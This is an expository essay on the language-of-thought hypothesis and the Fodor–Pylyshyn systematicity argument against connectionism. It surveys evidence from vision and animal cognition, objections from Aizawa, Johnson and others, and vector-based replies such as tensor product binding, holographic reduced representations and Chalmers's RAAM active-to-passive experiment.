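Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Best Game in Town*, restated the language-of-thought hypothesis so that psychologists could test it piece by piece. They list six properties of language-like representations. A system might lack some of them and still have a language of thought, but the hypothesis predicts that they tend to occur together. They looked for these properties in vision, in infants and animals, and in fast automatic judgements, to avoid simply rediscovering the structure of spoken language. Much of their evidence concerns object files, the representations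 that the visual system uses to track an object as it moves and to store some of its features.

Sentences have discrete constituents. A writer can delete "square" from "that is a pink square object" and leave the rest intact, whereas in a picture of a pink square the same patch of paint represents both the colour and the shape. Visual memory is more like the sentence in this respect. People who have seen a picture of a book may forget whether it was open but remember its colour, or the reverse, and forgetting one feature does not make them more likely to forget the other. This counts against the idea that they store a single picture that fades as a whole. But a mind that kept these features in separate lists could also forget them independently, so the evidence does not show that the features combine as words do in a sentence.

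Role-filler independence means that a role stays the same whatever fills it, and a filler stays the same whatever role it has. John is the same John whether he is the lover or the beloved. Maps don't fully have this property, because moving a symbol, such as the cartographer's mountain, also changes its relations to the others. In one experiment, people searched a series of images for a particular arrangement. When the target was a phone in a cup, for example, they mistakenly responded more often to an egg in a pan than to a book on a table. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues think this is about as clear a demonstration of role-filler independence as anyone could expect. The mistakes do show that vision registers containment across very different objects, but a simple detector for containment, with no record of which thing was inside which, would produce them too.

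In a representation with predicate-argument structure, such as "John smokes", a predicate applies to an argument and the result is true or false. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues require the vehicle, meaning the representation itself, to have this structure. A single network node for the proposition that John smokes could express the same content but would lack the structure. They also point out that in "that red object is round", "red" helps to pick out the object, while "round" is predicated of it. Object files seem to make a similar division. When an object disappears behind a screen, people go on tracking it as the same object if it emerges at the right place and time, even if its colour has changed. On this interpretation, place and time help to pick out the object, and the visual system predicates colour of it. The division is not fixed, however, because in some experiments colour also helps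 people track objects.

The evidence for logical operators comes largely from experiments with cups. An experimenter hides a reward in one of two cups, A and B, and then shows that A is empty. An animal that chooses B may have reasoned "A or B; not A; therefore B", or it may have started with two unconnected thoughts, that the reward may be in A and that it may be in B, and dropped the first. Mody and Carey devised a harder version with two pairs of cups and a reward hidden in each pair. If one cup is shown to be empty, the other cup in that pair must hold a reward, while each cup in the other pair only might. An animal that only ruled out the empty cup would treat the remaining three as equally likely and choose the certain one about a third of the time.

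An African grey parrot called Griffin outperformed five-year-old children on a modified version of the two-cup test, choosing the cup certain to hold the reward on nearly every trial. Children of two and a half pass the original test but fail this version. Griffin's success rules out the simplest alternative to logical reasoning. But according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers still disagree about whether animals and children solve these tasks using symbols for "not" and "or", or by imagining the possibilities.

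A representation is inferentially promiscuous if the mind can use it in many inferences, automatically and without the help of spoken language. Psychologists have long known that people tend to accept bad arguments for conclusions they already believe. More recent experiments found that an argument's validity also affects how people judge whether its conclusion is believable. For example, people take longer to reject "penguins fly" after reading "all birds fly" and "penguins are birds", which imply it, than after reading premises that don't imply it. This happens even when they are told to ignore the argument and judge only whether the conclusion is believable, and it persists when they have to hold other things in memory at the same time. In this example, the valid argument also mentions flying before the conclusion does, so experimenters have to rule out the effect of the repeated word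 before they can conclude that people respond to logical form.

Finally, a language can have abstract content. The word "bottle" applies to bottles of any shape or colour, whereas a picture of a bottle has to show some shape. In one type of experiment, people briefly see an item inside each of two objects, which then move to new positions. People identify a test item faster if it appears in the same object as before. They are also faster when the first item is a picture of an apple and the test item is the word "apple", so the object file, the mind's temporary record of an object, apparently stores the category as well as the image. In similar experiments with words, this advantage did not extend to associated items such as bread and butter. Bumblebees show a more modest kind of abstraction, in that they can recognise by sight an object they have only touched in the dark.

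### Language-like properties and language-like mechanisms

The properties are not all independent evidence for the hypothesis. As Quilty-Dunn and colleagues define it, predicate-argument structure requires both discrete constituents and role-filler independence, so finding all three together is unsurprising. The hypothesis gets more support when less closely related properties occur together, such as abstract content and discrete constituents in object files.

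Attah and Machery raise a more serious difficulty in *Is evidence of language-like properties evidence of a language-of-thought architecture?* (2023). Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept that the mind uses many formats, including images, maps and vectors. Attah and Machery argue that the evidence is consistent with these other formats, and that this undermines the case for a language of thought. For example, the containment detector and the separate lists of features would each give a system one language-like property in its behaviour without giving it anything like a sentence.

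In *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, Lupyan (2023) argues that human thought fits poorly with the language-of-thought hypothesis's predictions about discrete constituents, role-filler independence and logical operators, and that the hypothesis is better as an account of how people ought to think. In their reply to the commentaries, *The language-of-thought hypothesis as a working hypothesis in cognitive science*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) emphasise that many specific empirical questions remain open.

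The six properties remain useful despite Attah and Machery's objection. A behavioural finding is stronger evidence when researchers can say which rival mechanisms would have produced a different result, as Mody and Carey did in their four-cup experiment. In an artificial network, researchers can also examine the mechanism directly.

### Two hypotheses about a language of thought

Chalmers (2023), in *The computational and the representational language-of-thought hypotheses*, argues that the six properties support only the weaker of two hypotheses. This weaker, representational hypothesis is that thought involves representations with sentence-like structure. For example, people combine a representation of Biden with a representation of being president to judge that Biden is president, and they reuse the representation of Biden to judge that he is from Delaware. Chalmers accepts this hypothesis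 and thinks most philosophers and cognitive scientists do too. The stronger, computational hypothesis adds that the basic units of representation are also the basic units of computation. Chalmers associates this hypothesis with Fodor and rejects it.

A conventional symbolic program may use the symbol JOHN to stand for John. The program can copy the symbol, move it or check whether two tokens match, but no step depends on anything inside the symbol. A programmer could replace JOHN with X17 throughout and the program would work as before. In a neural network, a vector of thousands of numbers might represent John, and the network multiplies and adds those numbers individually. Replacing the vector with an arbitrary one would usually change the results. Chalmers calls computation subsymbolic when its basic steps involve units that do not represent anything by themselves.

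A network can therefore satisfy one of the two hypotheses without satisfying the other. Chalmers gives the example of word embeddings in language models, where each word of "Biden is president" may have its own vector. The constituents are then discrete, but the model still computes with the individual numbers in those vectors. He thinks language models arguably combine structured representation with subsymbolic computation.

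Defenders of the computational hypothesis might appeal to experiments on concept learning. In one study, people learned invented words such as "wudsy", which might mean the tallest object that is either blue or green. Models of learning with a full set of built-in logical operators matched people's performance better than models that stored only simple features or compared new objects with remembered examples. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that people's minds use similar operations. Chalmers replies that such models usually describe what a learner infers, not the steps she takes to infer it, so a subsymbolic network could carry out the same inferences. He seems right about the models taken alone. To decide between the hypotheses, researchers would need evidence about the steps themselves, such as how long they take or where they go wrong.

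The line between symbolic and subsymbolic computation depends on the level of description. An ordinary computer stores JOHN as a string of bits, and its circuits operate on the bits. JOHN still counts as a basic unit because a programmer can explain what the program does without mentioning the bits. For a neural network, the corresponding question is whether we can explain its behaviour by referring only to whole representations and their arrangement.

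For a network's representation that John loves Mary to be classically structured, the network has to meet these conditions:

- Meaningful parts: the state has parts that represent John, loving and Mary, and the meaning of the whole depends on these parts and their arrangement.
- Presence: the parts are physically there whenever the whole is, and nothing has to compute them from it first.
- Reuse: parts of the same types occur, with the same meanings, when the network represents that Mary loves John.
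- Structure-sensitive processing: the same operation applies to any state with the right arrangement, and changing who fills which role changes the result accordingly.

A network that meets all of these conditions except presence has non-classical structure. Chalmers's computational hypothesis also requires the network's operations to treat each basic part as a single unit.

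## The argument that thought must be classically structured

The revival of neural networks in the 1980s became known as connectionism, and some of its supporters hoped to explain the mind without symbols. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that this could not work. They pointed out that a person who can think one thought can also think related ones, and claimed that only classical structure could explain why.

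### Productivity

Anyone who can think that Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter can also think that she gave it to John's daughter's daughter, or to John's daughter's daughter's daughter. Thought is productive in the sense that, although memory and attention are limited, no thought in the series seems to be the last that a person could have in principle. A finite brain can't store infinitely many separate representations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the only known way to get infinitely many from a finite stock is recursion. Recursion applies rules repeatedly to their own results, so the representations it builds have parts.

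Two leading connectionists, David Rumelhart and James McClelland, doubted that people have an unlimited capacity of this kind. They pointed out that readers struggle with "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which has only two clauses nested inside a third. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that other recursive sentences are easy to understand, such as those in the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, which keeps adding clauses. They also noted that people do better with the hard sentences when they have more time or pencil and paper, which suggests that the limit comes from memory and attention rather than from their knowledge of the language.

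This reply is reasonable, but nobody can observe an infinite capacity, and a critic can treat it as a convenient idealisation that needs no explanation. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore set productivity aside and argued for the same conclusion from a weaker premise.

### Systematicity of thought and of inference

The weaker premise is that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn begin with language. A tourist can learn from a phrase book how to order coffee with milk and sugar in Turkish without being able to say anything else in Turkish. Native speakers never know their language in this way, and those who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". If understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, as is usually assumed, then speakers who can think one of these thoughts must also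 be able to think the other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn call a mind punctate if its abilities are unrelated to one another, like the entries in a phrase book. Such a mind might be able to think seventy-four unrelated thoughts and no others. They claim that there are no punctate minds, even among animals. If there were, a trainer might be able to teach some animal to choose a picture in which a square is larger than a triangle, but never one in which the triangle is larger. They are "prepared to bet" that animals are not usually like this, though they allow for exceptions such as the shape of a predator, which an animal might recognise as an unanalysed whole.

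Thoughts in the same family are also related in meaning. Someone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, but may not be able to think that quarks are made of gluons. The classical theory can explain this only if each part of a thought means roughly the same thing wherever it occurs. Inference also depends on this. We can infer that turtles are slower than Ferraris from the premises that turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, but only if "slower than" has the same meaning in all three statements.

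The systematicity of inference is a separate claim, about which conclusions a thinker can draw. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that anyone who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store", and from a version with four names, can also infer it from a version with three. If each premise were an unstructured node in a network, a mind could draw the first two inferences but not the third, or draw the inference only from premises it had acquired at a certain time. On the classical theory, neither is possible, because the mind applies the same operation to every conjunction.

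The two kinds of systematicity support different parts of the classical theory. Systematicity of thought would be evidence that representations share parts, while systematicity of inference would be evidence that mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged.

### The argument in eight steps

By "cognitive architecture", Fodor and Pylyshyn mean the basic operations and resources with which a mind handles its representations, the sort of thing that a computer's user manual would describe. Murat Aydede, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reconstructs their argument roughly as follows:

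1. Cognition involves representations and processes that operate on them, and any adequate theory must include both.
2. It is a law of nature that thought is productive and systematic, and that inference is systematic.
3. A theory of cognitive architecture is adequate only if it guarantees these properties, because only then does it explain why they are a law.
4. An architecture can guarantee them only if it has representations with a compositional structure and processes that respond to that structure.
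5. A connectionist architecture either has these features or lacks them.
6. If it has them, it implements a language of thought and is not a rival to the classical theory.
7. If it lacks them, it cannot guarantee systematicity, so it is false as a theory of cognitive architecture.
8. Therefore, connectionism is either a theory of how the brain implements a classical architecture or a false theory of cognitive architecture.

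Fodor and Pylyshyn allow that a neural network can be systematic. An engineer could choose to build only networks that can represent that Mary loves John if they can represent that John loves Mary. But she could just as easily build an equally good network that can represent one and not the other. The connectionist framework therefore does not explain, they argue, why every mind we find is systematic. They add that stipulating that all brains are systematic networks would not help connectionists, who would still have to explain how nature produces only those.

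### Why no mind has only three of the four sentences

A very small language shows the difference between the two theories. It has two names, a and b, and one relation, R, which might mean "loves". Its four sentences are aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb.

A mind could store the four sentences aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb as a list, with one unstructured node for each. Any selection from the list is also a list, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible minds of this kind. Four of them lack exactly one sentence, including one that can represent aRa, aRb and bRb but not bRa.

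Now suppose that the mind has the three symbols a, b and R, and one rule:

Sentence → Name R Name

The rule produces the same four sentences, but removing a symbol cannot remove bRa alone. Without b, only aRa remains, and without R there are no sentences. A mind that uses this rule can therefore have all four sentences, one or none, but not three.

With 20 names there are 20 × 20 = 400 sentences. The grammar now needs 21 symbols and the same rule, while the list needs 400 entries. If the thinker learns one more name, the grammar provides 41 new sentences, since 21 × 21 = 441. The list needs 41 new entries, and the thinker could gain some without the others. The main problem with the list is that it does not explain why nobody has only 399 of the original 400 sentences. Its size matters less, because a brain could easily store 400 entries.

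A connectionist could shorten the list by giving the network separate features for John as lover and John as beloved. With 20 names, it would need 40 features, plus one for R. But Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that if these features have no parts, John-as-lover is no more related to John-as-beloved than it is to "has a handle". A mind could have the first without the second, and then it could think that John loves each of the others but couldn't think that any of them loves John.

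### Is thought really systematic?

A few philosophers, including Patricia and Paul Churchland, reject the argument at its first step. They expect a mature science of the mind to describe neural networks without mentioning representations, in which case there would be no systematic representations to explain. Most connectionists, however, describe their own models as having representations.

A more common objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Daniel Dennett among others, is that Fodor and Pylyshyn exaggerate how systematic thought is. The objection is plausible for animals, because Fodor and Pylyshyn offered little more than a bet that animal thought is systematic. It is much harder to believe that a person could be able to think that John loves Mary but unable to think that Mary loves John.

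Johnson (2004), in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, argues that even human language is not systematic. He starts from a natural definition, on which a language is systematic if words of the same kind can always replace one another without making a sentence ungrammatical. "Put" and "stow" are both transitive verbs, but English allows "John stowed his gear" and not "John put his gear". Similarly, it allows "Alice showed Martha the book" but not "Alice described Martha the book". A defender could say that these verbs belong to different kinds after all. But if we divide words into new kinds whenever they behave differently, the claim that language is systematic becomes trivial, because words of the same kind are then interchangeable by definition.

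He then imagines a network that accepts "John loves Sue" but rejects "Sue loves John". Someone could say it has learned a fully systematic language in which "John" and "Sue" are words of different kinds. On this view, the network has learned English incorrectly but has no special problem with systematicity.

Johnson thinks the evidence for the systematicity of thought is even weaker. Philosophers mostly infer that thought is systematic from the supposed systematicity of language, or find it obvious by introspection, and he trusts neither source. He can imagine a small black box inside a large glass sphere, for example, but doubts that he can imagine the large sphere inside the small box.

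Johnson's examples show that Fodor and Pylyshyn needed a more careful definition, but they do less damage to the argument. "John put his gear" is bad English, but most readers can work out a thought it might express, and Johnson allows that some ungrammatical sentences have clear meanings. The sphere example is a problem for mental pictures, but a person can still think that the large sphere is inside the small box, and must be able to think it in order to judge that it is impossible. No human speaker is like the imaginary network, however its vocabulary is described. People never treat "John" and "Sue" as words of different kinds in this way, and a theory of the mind should explain why. The argument therefore needs only the modest claim that, for ordinary names and relations, people who can think aRb can also think bRa.

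The claim that inference is systematic is less secure. Terence Horgan and John Tienson argue that people break the rules of deductive logic more often than they would if they were applying mechanical rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn can explain some of these failures, since they allow that an inference may be too long or complicated for a person who can manage a shorter one of the same type. This explains the mistakes of someone who loses track of five alternatives, but not those of people who accept a bad argument because they already believe its conclusion. The claim is most convincing for very simple inferences, such as inferring "John went to the store" from "John and Mary went to the store".

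### Evolution and interpretation

Even if thought is systematic, classical structure may not be the reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an evolutionary explanation by Braddon-Mitchell and Fitzpatrick that does not appeal to structured representations. Horgan and Tienson similarly emphasise that survival depends on tracking objects as their properties change. An animal that can notice a snake behind a rock, but not a rock behind a snake, would often misjudge where it is safe to step.

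Evolution could explain why we find no punctate minds, since creatures with gaps in their thinking might have died out. But that would not explain how the survivors' brains work. Natural selection might have added representations one at a time, but only for things that mattered to our ancestors. When Ann meets a new colleague, she can immediately think that he loves Mary and that Mary loves him, and evolution cannot have prepared a separate representation for either thought. Whatever selection favoured must therefore include some mechanism for combining new representations with old ones, and we would still need to find out what that mechanism is.

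Andy Clark suggests instead that systematicity follows from how we attribute thoughts. On this view, we attribute them as parts of a larger pattern, as Davidson's interpreter does when she interprets a stranger. If someone said "John loves Mary" but showed no grasp of what it would be for Mary to love John, we might doubt that she was thinking about love at all. The absence of punctate minds, which could think the first thought but not the second, would then be a conceptual matter, like the absence of married bachelors.

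In reply to a similar suggestion by Christopher Peacocke, Johnson argues that if only members of a systematic family count as thoughts, then thoughts are systematic by definition, but we can still ask whether human beings have thoughts in this sense. If they do, something in their brains must give them the required abilities. Clark's proposal therefore redescribes the problem without removing it.

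### Gaps in a grammar

Kenneth Aizawa raised the more damaging objection that the classical theory does not guarantee systematicity either. A grammar might have one category of names for lovers, containing only a, and another for those they love, containing both a and b. It would produce aRa and aRb but never bRa or bRb. A mind with this grammar would have compositional representations but not be systematic. To rule out such a mind, the classical theorist has to assume that the mind uses a single category of names in both positions.

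Robert Hadley concluded that classical and connectionist theories can each explain why thought is systematic, because each entails that it is, given suitable extra assumptions. Aizawa (2003), in *The Systematicity of Inference*, replies that entailing a fact is not enough to explain it. He argues that both theories fail by Fodor and Pylyshyn's own standard because they rely on arbitrary assumptions.

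The history of astronomy illustrates this standard. Venus never appears far from the sun in the sky. Ptolemy, who believed that the sun and planets circle the earth, could account for this only by making the motion of Venus keep pace with the sun's. In Copernicus's theory, it follows because Venus orbits closer to the sun than the earth does. Both theories entail the observation, but Ptolemy's does so only with an assumption added to fit it. In a later paper, *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, Aizawa describes the arguments as inferences to the best explanation, where a better explanation is simpler and less ad hoc.

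Fodor and Pylyshyn had already suggested in reply that a classical mind is systematic by default. They wrote that a classical theory would "have to go out of its way" to explain a mind that could represent aRb but not bRa. In the small language, the theory would need a second category of names or a special exception, whereas a list can have a gap without anything extra. They also cited evidence that children learning to speak never go through a stage of building noun phrases differently for subjects and objects. This suggests that people have a single category, but it does not explain why.

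The reply shows that the simplest classical grammar is systematic, but not that a mind would have the simplest grammar, and Johnson's examples give some reason to doubt that it would. English is compositional but still has arbitrary restrictions on verbs such as "put" and "describe", and a language of thought that closely resembled English could have similar gaps. The default reply therefore gives the classical theory an advantage over an unstructured list, but not the guarantee that the third premise requires. Aizawa reaches a similar verdict in *Putting Matters in Perspective*, the last chapter of his book. He finds Fodor and Pylyshyn partly vindicated because the classical theory explains some of the systematic relations among thoughts that its rivals do not.

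### A repair from category theory

Phillips and Wilson (2010), in *Categorial Compositionality*, accept that both theories need ad hoc assumptions and compare both theories with Ptolemy's astronomy. They look for a better explanation in category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes things by the maps between them. In category theory, a universal construction, such as a product, is determined by a single condition.

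Let N be the set of names, {a, b}. A product of N with itself is a set P with two maps to N, one giving the lover and the other the beloved. For any set Z, and any way of assigning a lover and a beloved to each member of Z, exactly one map from Z to P must agree with those assignments.

Suppose P contains only aRa, aRb and bRb. Let Z have one member, a situation in which b is the lover and a is the beloved. No member of P matches this situation, so no map from Z to P agrees with the assignments, and P is not a product. If P contained two copies of bRa, there would be two suitable maps, and P would still not be a product. Only a set that contains each of the four combinations exactly once satisfies the condition.

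Phillips and Wilson (2011) argue in *Categorial Compositionality II* that every complete theory must explain why our capacities fall into particular groups and not into some other, arbitrary collection. If a mind's representations of who loves whom form a product, then it can represent all four cases, and no separate assumption is needed to exclude a mind that can represent only three.

The repair is elegant, but it leaves a similar problem unsolved. A critic can ask why a brain should build products rather than something else, much as Aizawa asked why a classical mind should have only one category of names. The condition describes a system without gaps but does not identify the mechanism that produces one, and a grammar or a neural network might satisfy it equally well.

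### The dilemma for neural networks

If Fodor and Pylyshyn are right, connectionists face a dilemma, which Brian McLaughlin restates in *Systematicity redux*. Either connectionism cannot explain systematicity, and so is not an adequate theory of cognitive architecture, or it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought, and so is not an alternative to one. Some researchers, such as Gary Marcus, accept the second option and use neural networks to study how a brain might carry out symbolic computation.

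Whether the dilemma is unavoidable depends on the first four premises and the sixth. Most classical theorists and most connectionists accept that cognition involves representations. The claim that thought is systematic still holds for human beings and for ordinary names and relations, and so does a limited version of the claim about inference. The claim that thought is productive depends on an idealisation that a critic can reject.

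The third premise is too strong, because requiring a theory to guarantee systematicity would rule out the classical theory along with its rivals. A more reasonable requirement is that a theory make systematicity expected rather than coincidental, as a simple grammar does and an unstructured list does not.

This weaker requirement removes most of the support for the fourth premise. Fodor and Pylyshyn showed that a grammar explains systematicity better than a list does, but they needed to show that no other explanation would work. A network might be systematic because of how it learned, or because its vectors encode structure without containing the parts. Defenders of the second explanation also reject the sixth premise, because they think a network can have structured representations without implementing a classical system. They still have to explain why such a network can represent bRa if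 it can represent aRb.

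## How a vector can encode structure without containing its parts

The number 2250 can encode the sentence "P and Q". Let the code for "P" be 1, for "and" 2 and for "Q" 3. Now take the first three prime numbers, raise each to the code of the symbol in the same position, and multiply the results:

2¹ × 3² × 5³ = 2250

Logicians call this method Gödel numbering. Anyone who has the number can recover the sentence by division. The number 2250 can be divided by 2 once, by 3 twice and by 5 three times, so the symbols are "P", "and" and "Q", in that order. Since a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, no other string of symbols has this number. "Q and P", for example, is 2³ × 3² × 5¹ = 360.

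The parts of the sentence are not parts of its number, 2250. On its own, "P" has the number 2 and "Q" has the number 8. The numeral 2250 contains no 8, and it begins with a 2 only by coincidence.

In *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989), Tim van Gelder asked what compositional structure is, and in 1990 he distinguished two kinds. A system has concatenative compositionality if it builds complex representations by putting tokens of the parts together, so that the parts are present in the whole, as words are in a written sentence. Classical constituents require this kind. Functional compositionality requires only general, reliable procedures for producing the whole from its parts and for getting the parts back. Gödel numbers have functional but not concatenative compositionality. Van Gelder argued that the same is true of some neural networks, so a network could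 have structured representations without implementing a classical system.

Gödel numbering shows that a representation can store structure without containing the parts, but not that a system could use the structure in that form. To infer "P" from 2250, a machine would have to unpack the first symbol by dividing by 2 as many times as it could. Aydede, in *Language of Thought* (1997), reports a general consensus that a network has a language of thought if it must unpack its representations before it can apply rules to them. Connectionists who wanted a real alternative to a language of thought therefore needed vectors that a network could process without unpacking them.

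### Binding names to roles by multiplication

Suppose a network represents John by the vector (1, 0) and Mary by (0, 1). The simplest way to combine them is to add them, which gives (1, 1) whether John loves Mary or Mary loves John. Adding vectors for the two roles as well doesn't help. If the lover role is (1, 0) and the beloved role is (0, 1), the total is (2, 2) in both cases, because a sum does not record which name goes with which role.

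Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn considered only networks with this defect. In their main example each concept has its own node, so the network can represent a combination of concepts only by activating their nodes together. They added that nothing would change if each node were a pattern over a cluster of units, but gave little argument for this. Chalmers points out that if their reasoning applied to every network, it would also apply to one that implements a Turing machine, and they accepted that such a network can have compositional representations. He thinks they overlooked the possibility that the pattern for a concept might change with the concept's role.

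The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky had already devised a method that uses this possibility. Smolensky, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), multiplies each filler by its role and adds up the results:

T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Here f₁ is the first filler, r₁ is its role, and ⊗ is the outer product, also called the tensor product. The outer product multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role and puts the results in a table, with a row for each number in the filler and a column for each number in the role. In a neural network, each entry in the table is the activation of one node.

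For "John loves Mary", the network binds John to the lover role and Mary to the beloved role, and then adds the two tables:

```
John ⊗ lover     Mary ⊗ beloved     John loves Mary
    1  0      +       0  0       =        1  0
    0  0              0  1                0  1
```

For "Mary loves John", it binds the same names to the opposite roles:

```
Mary ⊗ lover     John ⊗ beloved     Mary loves John
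    0  0      +       0  1       =        0  1
    1  0              0  0                1  0
```

The two sentences now have different representations. (The verb is the same in both, so the example leaves it out. A fuller version would bind "loves" to a third role.)

The network retrieves the vector for the lover by multiplying the table by the lover vector. It multiplies the entries of each row by the corresponding entries of the vector and adds the products. For "John loves Mary", the first row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and the second gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0. The result is (1, 0), the vector for John. Multiplying the table by the beloved vector gives (0, 1), the vector for Mary.

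This partly explains why a network that can represent aRb can also represent bRa. If it has vectors for two names and two roles, and can bind any name to any role, it can represent all four combinations. An engineer would have to add a special restriction to build a network that could represent only three, just as a classical theorist would have to add an exception to the simple grammar for these sentences.

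### Roles that overlap

In this example, the lover and beloved vectors each have a zero where the other has a one, so when the network retrieves the lover, the beloved adds nothing to the result. Vectors that a network has learned will usually overlap to some degree.

Suppose the beloved role is (0.6, 0.8) instead, while everything else stays the same. "John loves Mary" then becomes:

```
John ⊗ lover     Mary ⊗ beloved     John loves Mary
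    1  0      +      0    0      =       1    0
    0  0             0.6  0.8            0.6  0.8
```

Multiplying this table by the lover vector (1, 0) gives (1, 0.6), which is the vector for John plus 0.6 times the vector for Mary. The amount of interference from Mary's vector depends on how similar the two roles are. We can measure this similarity by multiplying the role vectors' corresponding entries and adding the results: 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6.

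The network can remove the interference by multiplying the table by a different vector, called the dual of the lover role. The dual's dot product must be 1 with the lover vector and 0 with the beloved vector. The first condition makes its first entry 1. The second then requires 0.6 + 0.8y = 0, so its second entry, y, is −0.75. Multiplying the table by (1, −0.75) gives 1 from the first row and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 from the second, so the result is (1, 0), exactly the vector for John.

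A role vector has a dual only if it is not a weighted sum of the other role vectors. If beloved were (2, 0), it would be twice the lover vector, and no vector could have a dot product of 1 with one and 0 with the other. As two role vectors become more alike, the dual needs larger entries, which magnify noise in the activations. With beloved at (0.96, 0.28), for example, the dual of the lover role is about (1, −3.4).

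The number of dimensions also limits how many roles the network can read out exactly. In two dimensions, if two role vectors are independent, any third is a weighted sum of them, so the network can't read out all three roles exactly. It can still read them out approximately, with interference that grows as it stores more bindings. Smolensky (1987), in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems*, says that the representation "saturates gracefully" as the structures get larger.

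### The cost in dimensions, and a way to reduce it

Tensor products get large quickly. If each filler has 100 numbers and each role has 10, a bound pair has 100 × 10 = 1,000. The method is recursive, so the network can use a whole sentence as the filler of another role. To represent that Ann believes that John loves Mary, it could bind the table for "John loves Mary" to a role for what someone believes, but the result would have 10,000 numbers. A third level of nesting would bring it to 100,000.

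In the 1990s Tony Plate proposed a compressed alternative called holographic reduced representations. Fillers, roles and the results of binding them all have the same number of entries. The binding operation, circular convolution, is equivalent to forming the table of products and then adding the entries on each diagonal, where a diagonal that runs off one side of the table continues on the other. In a table with two rows and two columns, the first number in the result is the top-left entry plus the bottom-right, and the second is the top-right plus the bottom-left.

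With the original role vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), this compresses the table for "John loves Mary" to (2, 0) and the table for "Mary loves John" to (0, 2). The two sentences are still distinct, but others are not:

| Sentence | Tensor product (rows) | Compressed vector |
|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | 1 0 / 0 1 | (2, 0) |
| Mary loves John | 0 1 / 1 0 | (0, 2) |
| John loves John | 1 1 / 0 0 | (1, 1) |
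| Mary loves Mary | 0 0 / 1 1 | (1, 1) |

It is impossible to tell from (1, 1) whether John loved himself or Mary loved herself. Plate's solution was to use vectors of hundreds or more random numbers, which make collisions like this extremely unlikely. Reading out a role still gives only a noisy version of its filler, so the system chooses the closest match from a stored list of fillers. Nesting doesn't make the vector longer, but each binding adds noise, and the system eventually makes mistakes.

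Plate's method is one of a family called vector symbolic architectures. Chalmers later cited this family as one way to combine structured representations with subsymbolic computation, in which the basic steps operate on numbers that have no meaning individually.

### Turning active sentences into passive ones

Smolensky and Plate specified how their systems bind fillers to roles, whereas Jordan Pollack trained a network to learn its own compressed code. His recursive auto-associative memory, or RAAM, takes three vectors as input, passes them through a middle layer a third as wide as the combined input, and learns to reproduce all three. If it succeeds, the activations of the middle layer must carry the information in all three inputs. The first half of the network can then encode a phrase, and the second half can decode it. Since the code is the same length as one input vector, the network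 can take it as input again when encoding a larger phrase.

In 1990, Chalmers used a RAAM to test whether a network could process such codes without unpacking them. He made 125 active sentences from five names and five verbs, such as "John loves Michael", and the passive version of each, such as "Michael is loved by John". Each word was a vector of 13 numbers. He trained the RAAM until it could encode each of the 250 sentences as a single vector of 13 numbers and decode it.

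Chalmers then trained a second network to turn the code for an active sentence into the code for its passive, using 75 of the 125 pairs. When he gave it the codes for the other 50 active sentences, the RAAM decoded all 50 of its outputs as the correct passives. He also trained a network to turn passives into actives, and it got every new sentence right.

If the second network had merely memorised the 75 pairs, it should have done no better than chance on the other 50. The result is good evidence that the network responded to something the sentences had in common. But the test was made easier by the fact that the RAAM had already learned to encode all 250 sentences, so only the second network had to handle sentences it hadn't been trained on. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* notes that when Chalmers trained the RAAM on a random sample of the sentences, its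 ability to encode the others was limited. The paper attributes this to the word vectors he chose and reports perfect generalisation on his sentences with different vectors. Chalmers did not offer the experiment as a model of learning, since people don't need to hear more than half of all possible sentences before they can form a passive.

Tensor products make it easier to see how a system could rearrange a sentence without first taking it apart. With the overlapping roles, a single multiplication turns "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John":

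```
John loves Mary      exchange roles      Mary loves John
   1    0                0.6   0.8          0.6  0.8
   0.6  0.8       ×      0.8  −0.6     =    1    0
```

The table on the right is exactly what the network would get by binding Mary to the lover role and John to the beloved role. The middle table turns the lover vector into the beloved vector and vice versa. It has no effect on the fillers, so it would work for any two names, including ones the system had never encountered. A layer of a neural network could carry out the multiplication with fixed weights, without reading out a name at any step. This is structure-sensitive processing, because one operation applies to every sentence of this form and the result depends on who fills which role.

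### Can a part that is absent have effects?

Fodor and McLaughlin replied to Smolensky's method in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990). They accepted that a tensor product might have constituents "in an extended sense", but argued that these are not classical constituents, because the system does not token the parts when it tokens the whole. They also accused Smolensky of confusing a representation that has a structure with one that merely represents a structure. For example, the phrase "a sentence with a subject and a verb" describes a structure that the phrase itself lacks.

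They worried mainly about causation. In a passage that Aydede quotes, they wrote that if the constituents of the vector "aren't 'there'", it would be "a miracle" if the vector's effects depended on them. In a classical system, by contrast, the token for John is a physical part of the representation, so a mechanism can respond to it.

The multiplication above shows what is wrong with this argument. The four numbers in the table are the immediate causes of the output, but they depend on which names the network bound to which roles. If it had bound Bill rather than John to the lover role, the numbers would have been different, and the output would have had Bill as the beloved. So the effects of the whole vector can depend systematically on its constituent structure even though no part of the vector is a token for John. Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that only the numbers have effects, not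 the structure, but this objection would also apply to a neural network that implements a classical system, because it too works through its activations.

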